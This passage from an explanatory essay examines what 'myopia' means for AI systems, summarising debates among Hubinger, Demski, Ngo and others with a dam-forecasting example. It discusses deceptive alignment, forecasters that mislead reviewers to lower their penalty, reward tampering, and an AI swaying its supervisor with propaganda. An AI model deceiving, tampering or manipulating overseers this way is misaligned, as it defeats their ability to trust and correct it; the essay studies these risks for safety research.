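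Carlsmith lists several reasons for continued pessimism. Some tasks, perhaps including Yudkowsky's nanotechnology, may be too hard even to check. We may not be able to control what goals our systems end up with. A powerful short-term agent may also be easy to turn into a long-term one, and developers may find it more effective to train long-term agents directly. But if the AI fools its checker, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans optimised for an AI takeover. The dam's owner, for example, would get a maintenance schedule that impresses reviewers but does little to preserve the concrete.

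### Is pure prediction myopic by nature?

*AI safety via market making* calls pure prediction "not inherently myopic" in a footnote, because a prediction can affect whether it comes true. In that proposal, the predictor's forecast influences which argument the adversary writes, and the argument influences what the person ends up thinking. Hubinger adds that a predictor can still be myopic and predict well if it behaves like a counterfactual oracle rather than a "Predict-O-Matic", an imagined machine that learns to make self-fulfilling predictions. Demski, by contrast, had used predicting a sequence item by item as an example of myopia.

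These two statements don't conflict, because Demski's is about which scores count and Hubinger's is about how the predictor improves its score. The open-verdict forecaster that reports 0 to make its reviewers agree is per-step myopic, because it counts only today's penalty. Hubinger's reason is compatible with that, but it does show that the forecaster isn't consequence-blind. Demski would accept this, because he has pointed out that the weights w(n, i) can't represent consequence-blindness. No one in this exchange claims that prediction is cognitively myopic. Per-episode myopia depends on whether the predictor gives weight to scores in later episodes, which we can't tell from the word "prediction".

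Once we separate the definitions, what remains is an ambiguity in "pure prediction". It could mean giving the forecast with the best expected score, or giving the forecast that matches the evidence without counting its effects. A comment on Murphy and Kinniment's *Steering Behaviour* (2022), which reported the InstructGPT experiment described earlier, helps to show when the difference matters. Say a language model gives p as its prediction for the next word and r as its prediction for the word after that, given the next one. With a proper score, its total expected loss is

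L₁(p) + L₂(r).

If the text already exists, p doesn't appear in the second term. The model then minimises the total by minimising each term separately, so a model that looks ahead to the total makes the same predictions as one that takes the words one at a time. The commenter concluded that with a proper score there is no difference between "greedy" and "lookahead" prediction.

With linked questions, the second term becomes L₂(r, p), because publishing Monday's forecast changes Tuesday's question. One kind of predictor then reports 0.25 and the other 0.45. With the open verdict, the forecast influences the first term instead. With archived answers and sealed verdicts, the forecast has no influence, and both kinds of pure predictor report the same number.

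The argument also assumes that the model has enough capacity to minimise both terms at once. Real models share limited computation between their predictions, and much of the disagreement about language models comes from this.

### Is language-model pretraining myopic?

Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict existing text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* classifies it as neither cognitively myopic, since the model's computation takes later words into account, nor value-myopic, since training makes the model prepare for those words. But pretraining is consequence-blind, according to the paper, because the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

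The toy model from a reader of the post, with its shared component and two predictors, shows how all three can be true. In symbols, the predictions of z₁ and z₂ from a text x are

y = f(x), ẑ₁ = g₁(y), ẑ₂ = g₂(y, z₁).

Here f is the shared component, and g₂ receives the true z₁, not g₁'s prediction of it. Training adjusts f and g₁ to reduce the loss on z₁, and f and g₂ to reduce the loss on z₂.

Let x be an old dam's case file, z₁ whether its owner made repairs, and z₂ whether it failed. As before, the chance of repairs is 60%, and the chance of failure is 5% with repairs and 55% without. Failure is easier for g₂ to predict for repaired dams, where its lowest expected penalty is 0.0475, than for unrepaired ones, where it is 0.2475. But g₁ is consequence-blind in the sense that it has no incentive to predict repairs with certainty to help g₂. Doing so would add 0.16 to its own expected penalty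 and wouldn't help g₂, which reads in the file what the owner really did.

The reader's example for value myopia uses the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If x is 10, then z₁ is the tenth number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89. Suppose g₁ can compute such numbers and g₂ can't. Then g₁ might output 55.0000000000034, encoding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals so that g₂ only has to add the two numbers. During training, the loss on z₂ never reaches g₁ and g₂ doesn't see g₁'s output, so g₁ doesn't learn to do this. If g₁ started adding the extra digits anyway, training would soon remove them, because they make its own answer slightly wrong. So g₁ is also per-step myopic. It needn't be cognitively myopic, though, since working out z₂ may help it predict z₁.

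The shared component f isn't value-myopic, because training adjusts it to reduce both losses. It is still consequence-blind, but only because g₂ takes the true z₁ as input. If g₂ took g₁'s output instead, training would push f to make g₁ compute things that help g₂, unless the trainer stopped that gradient.

Substituting the definitions for the word "myopic" therefore settles most of the question. Pretraining doesn't produce cognitive myopia, but it does produce consequence-blindness when the text is fixed. It also produces per-episode myopia if each training text is an episode, since predictions about one text don't change the loss on another. Whether it produces per-step myopia depends on whether the term refers to the model's computation or its predictions. One reader objected that the post's "value myopia" differs from the usual notion, which concerns whether a model would output unlikely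 words to make the following text more predictable. The reader thought pretraining was myopic in the usual sense. The post makes the same claim but calls the property consequence-blindness.

A similar misunderstanding arose in the comments on *Steering Behaviour*. A commenter, gwern, asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to complete descriptions of orange animals in a zoo. For the tiger, it favoured "a". For the orangutan, it was split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an", though it went on to write "orangutan" either way. gwern attributed this to the many published texts that contain "a orangutan", and argued that a model that infers the noun to pick the article is not myopic. Kinniment replied that the post used a different definition, under which a model is myopic if it minimises the loss on the next token alone, even if it computes a lot about later tokens to do so. So gwern showed that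 GPT-3 isn't cognitively myopic, but on Kinniment's account it could still be per-step myopic.

One factual question remains however the forecaster is classified, namely whether a model still treats text as fixed when it is writing the text itself. According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, larger models often notice that they are generating text rather than predicting an existing document. Some readers had seen this too, but others doubted it and asked for a reproducible demonstration, which the comments don't provide.

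Another reader returned to the post after OpenAI released o1, which was trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering. Each token such a model writes feeds into its later computation, and the reward depends on the result, so the reader argued that its next-token prediction is definitely not consequence-blind. This applies to a dam forecaster that reasons before it answers. But the forecaster's reasoning can't change the archived answer it is scored against, so it can be consequence-blind about that answer but not about its own reasoning.

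### Does myopia rule out deception?

Most of this literature is motivated by fear of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later. When dxu asked in what sense a model that reasons about distant consequences was still myopic, Hubinger answered that it was non-deceptive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about". If myopia meant non-deception, it would rule out deception by definition, and the open question would be whether any capable system is myopic. Under the other definitions, the claim that myopia rules out deception needs an argument, and the arguments differ between definitions.

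The most common argument that myopia prevents deception is that a deceiver gives up reward now for reward later, which a myopic system won't do. This argument requires the learned objective, not just the training signal, to be myopic per step or per episode. *AI safety via market making* relies on per-episode myopia for reinforcement learning in general.

But this argument doesn't cover deception that is rewarded immediately. An open-verdict forecaster that reports 0 to make reviewers agree is misleading them to reduce today's penalty. In a similar concession about the market-making scheme, Hubinger suspected that a myopic trader or market-maker would not be deceptive in his sense, but would exploit weaknesses in the human approval signal in unsafe ways. The argument also assumes a suitable decision theory, since an agent that values only its current reward may still refuse to press the button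 that punishes its successor.

Consequence-blindness supports a different argument, that a forecaster which can't choose a number for its effect on the reader has no instrumental reason to deceive anyone, today or later. This doesn't rule out deception by imitation, because a blind model that predicts a deceiver's words will produce deceptive words. Cognitive myopia gives the simplest argument, since a system that doesn't think about the future can't plan a betrayal, but that argument doesn't apply to a forecaster that has to think about 2056.

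Richard Ngo's 2020 case against myopic training concerns the first of these definitions, applied to training and not to what the trained system wants. He considers an agent that learns to maximise its reward in the next time step. To teach such an agent anything useful, the supervisor has to judge each action by its likely long-term results, before seeing them. Ngo calls this judgement the approval function, M(s, a), for taking action a in situation s. He then points out that a far-sighted agent with discount factor γ would choose exactly the same actions if its reward were

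R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max over a′ of M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the situation that follows.

Suppose an AI adviser on the dam can propose repairs, which earn an approval of 5, or waiting, which earns 3. Next year's best proposal will earn 10 if the owner has made repairs and 6 if not, and γ is 0.5. The formula gives both proposals a reward of 0 this year (5 − 0.5 × 10 for repairs and 3 − 0.5 × 6 for waiting). The far-sighted adviser adds the discounted value of next year and gets 5 for repairs and 3 for waiting, the same as the supervisor's approval. Because long-term planning helps both advisers find the right answer, Ngo concludes that myopic training doesn't inherently prevent such planning.

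The equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with its training. A far-sighted agent would then seek out time steps where it can inflate its reward, while a myopic one wouldn't do so systematically. But Ngo thinks an agent is very unlikely to stumble on tampering by chance, so the aim should be to keep it from ever wanting to tamper.

He also doesn't think myopic training prevents manipulation. In his example, an AI writes a bestseller one paragraph at a time. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The propaganda sways the supervisor, who then approves of the opening more. A supervisor who couldn't predict the book well enough to be swayed probably couldn't predict well enough to teach the AI anything difficult, such as building a rocket, where the choice of nuts and bolts matters months later.

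Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training needn't produce myopic thinking, but still defended such training because small errors in a reward can make a catastrophe the best outcome for the agent, and he thought small errors in approval were unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing program that went round in circles, which a person approving each move would not have allowed. Ngo answered that to approve of new and clever strategies, a supervisor has to predict and rate their outcomes, which brings back the problems of reward.

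Hubinger replied that he cared much more about myopic cognition, meaning a goal about the agent's own output, than about myopic training, and that a far-sighted training procedure might well produce a myopic agent. He also thought that Ngo's argument about manipulation didn't apply to an agent that learns by imitating its overseer. Such an overseer works out its own answer without ever judging the agent's actions, and the agent's loss is the distance between the two answers. The sealed verdict, unlike the open one, has this structure. Ngo conceded the point, but didn't expect pure imitation to compete with other methods.

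Demski sided partly with Ngo. He saw no significant difference between myopically imitating a far-sighted learner and being one, so calling the imitator myopic seemed misleading to him. Hubinger replied that the difference is internal. An imitator copies the original's odd habits, while a system pursuing reward directly does not. A system optimizing for the lowest total loss across episodes would also give simpler answers than HCH would, to make its own job easier later, which is another form of the exaggeration from the linked questions.

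Most of Ngo's case and most of Hubinger's can both be true. A trainer can score the dam forecaster daily and still get a far-sighted one, and a forecaster whose only goal is to match the sealed verdict would still have no reason to deceive anyone. They disagree mainly about how to get the second kind of forecaster. In the 2021 exchange, Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it has to do the long-term planning anyway. Hubinger agreed that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with the wrong goal, and pointed to the later steps of his plan. He also argued that myopia is easier to specify than obedience, because we already know how to build myopic optimisers if they needn't be competitive, and Ngo asked which optimisers he meant.

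The loan experiments in MONA have since shown a benefit of step-wise training that Ngo had not found in 2020, though they didn't test deception as a long-term strategy. His worry that such training would make AI less capable remains open. In Filan's 2025 interview with David Lindner about the method, they discussed whether it could produce AI that is smarter than people.

### Should we drop the word?

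Several comments on *Steering Behaviour* question whether "myopia" helps us understand language models. Their doubts suggest naming the specific property instead, though none of them explicitly proposes dropping the term.

One commenter was sceptical of how people use such abstractions to reason about machine learning. This commenter said that what matters is the probability of deceptive alignment, and wouldn't have guessed that the post's kind of myopia was among the top five risk factors. Another called this myopia "more like a compelling metaphor than a useful technical concept" and gave the example of beam search, which generates text by keeping several candidate continuations and picking the one with the best overall probability, not the best next word. Beam search would remove almost all myopia within a sentence, but the commenter found it hard to believe that it would make a model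 more or less dangerous.

The commenter who doubted the top-five ranking also described three models that all avoid the letter standing for an abusive option. One has a prompt saying that the AI never says anything offensive, another has learned to imitate the first without the prompt, and a third was rewarded for whole conversations without offensive language. The commenter thought that either all three should be called myopic or none should. A co-author of the post called the first consistent with myopia and the third probably not, and asked how the second had been trained. Since the three models behave the same way, a label that separates them must refer to how the behaviour arose or what it is for, and the experiment measured neither.

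The same author's reason to keep it is that a model that thinks about later words only to predict the next one is at least plausibly free of the pressure to seek power or resources as a means to other ends, while a model that accepts a worse prediction now for a better total later is at risk of developing that tendency. The post treats non-myopia as a likely precursor of deceptive alignment that researchers might detect while a model is still too weak to hide anything. Non-myopia could also cause ordinary problems. If training penalises false statements more than evasive ones, a model that plans ahead might become deliberately vague to avoid answering a hard question.

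This defence works for per-step myopia in the learned objective, the property the author describes. It wouldn't work for cognitive myopia, which gwern had already used the animals to rule out for GPT-3, and it doesn't protect anyone from an open-verdict forecaster that misleads its reviewer the same day. Someone who wants to keep the word "myopic" can therefore add what the system is short-sighted about. A trainer could test whether the dam forecaster is "myopic about later penalties" or "blind to its effect on the reviewer".
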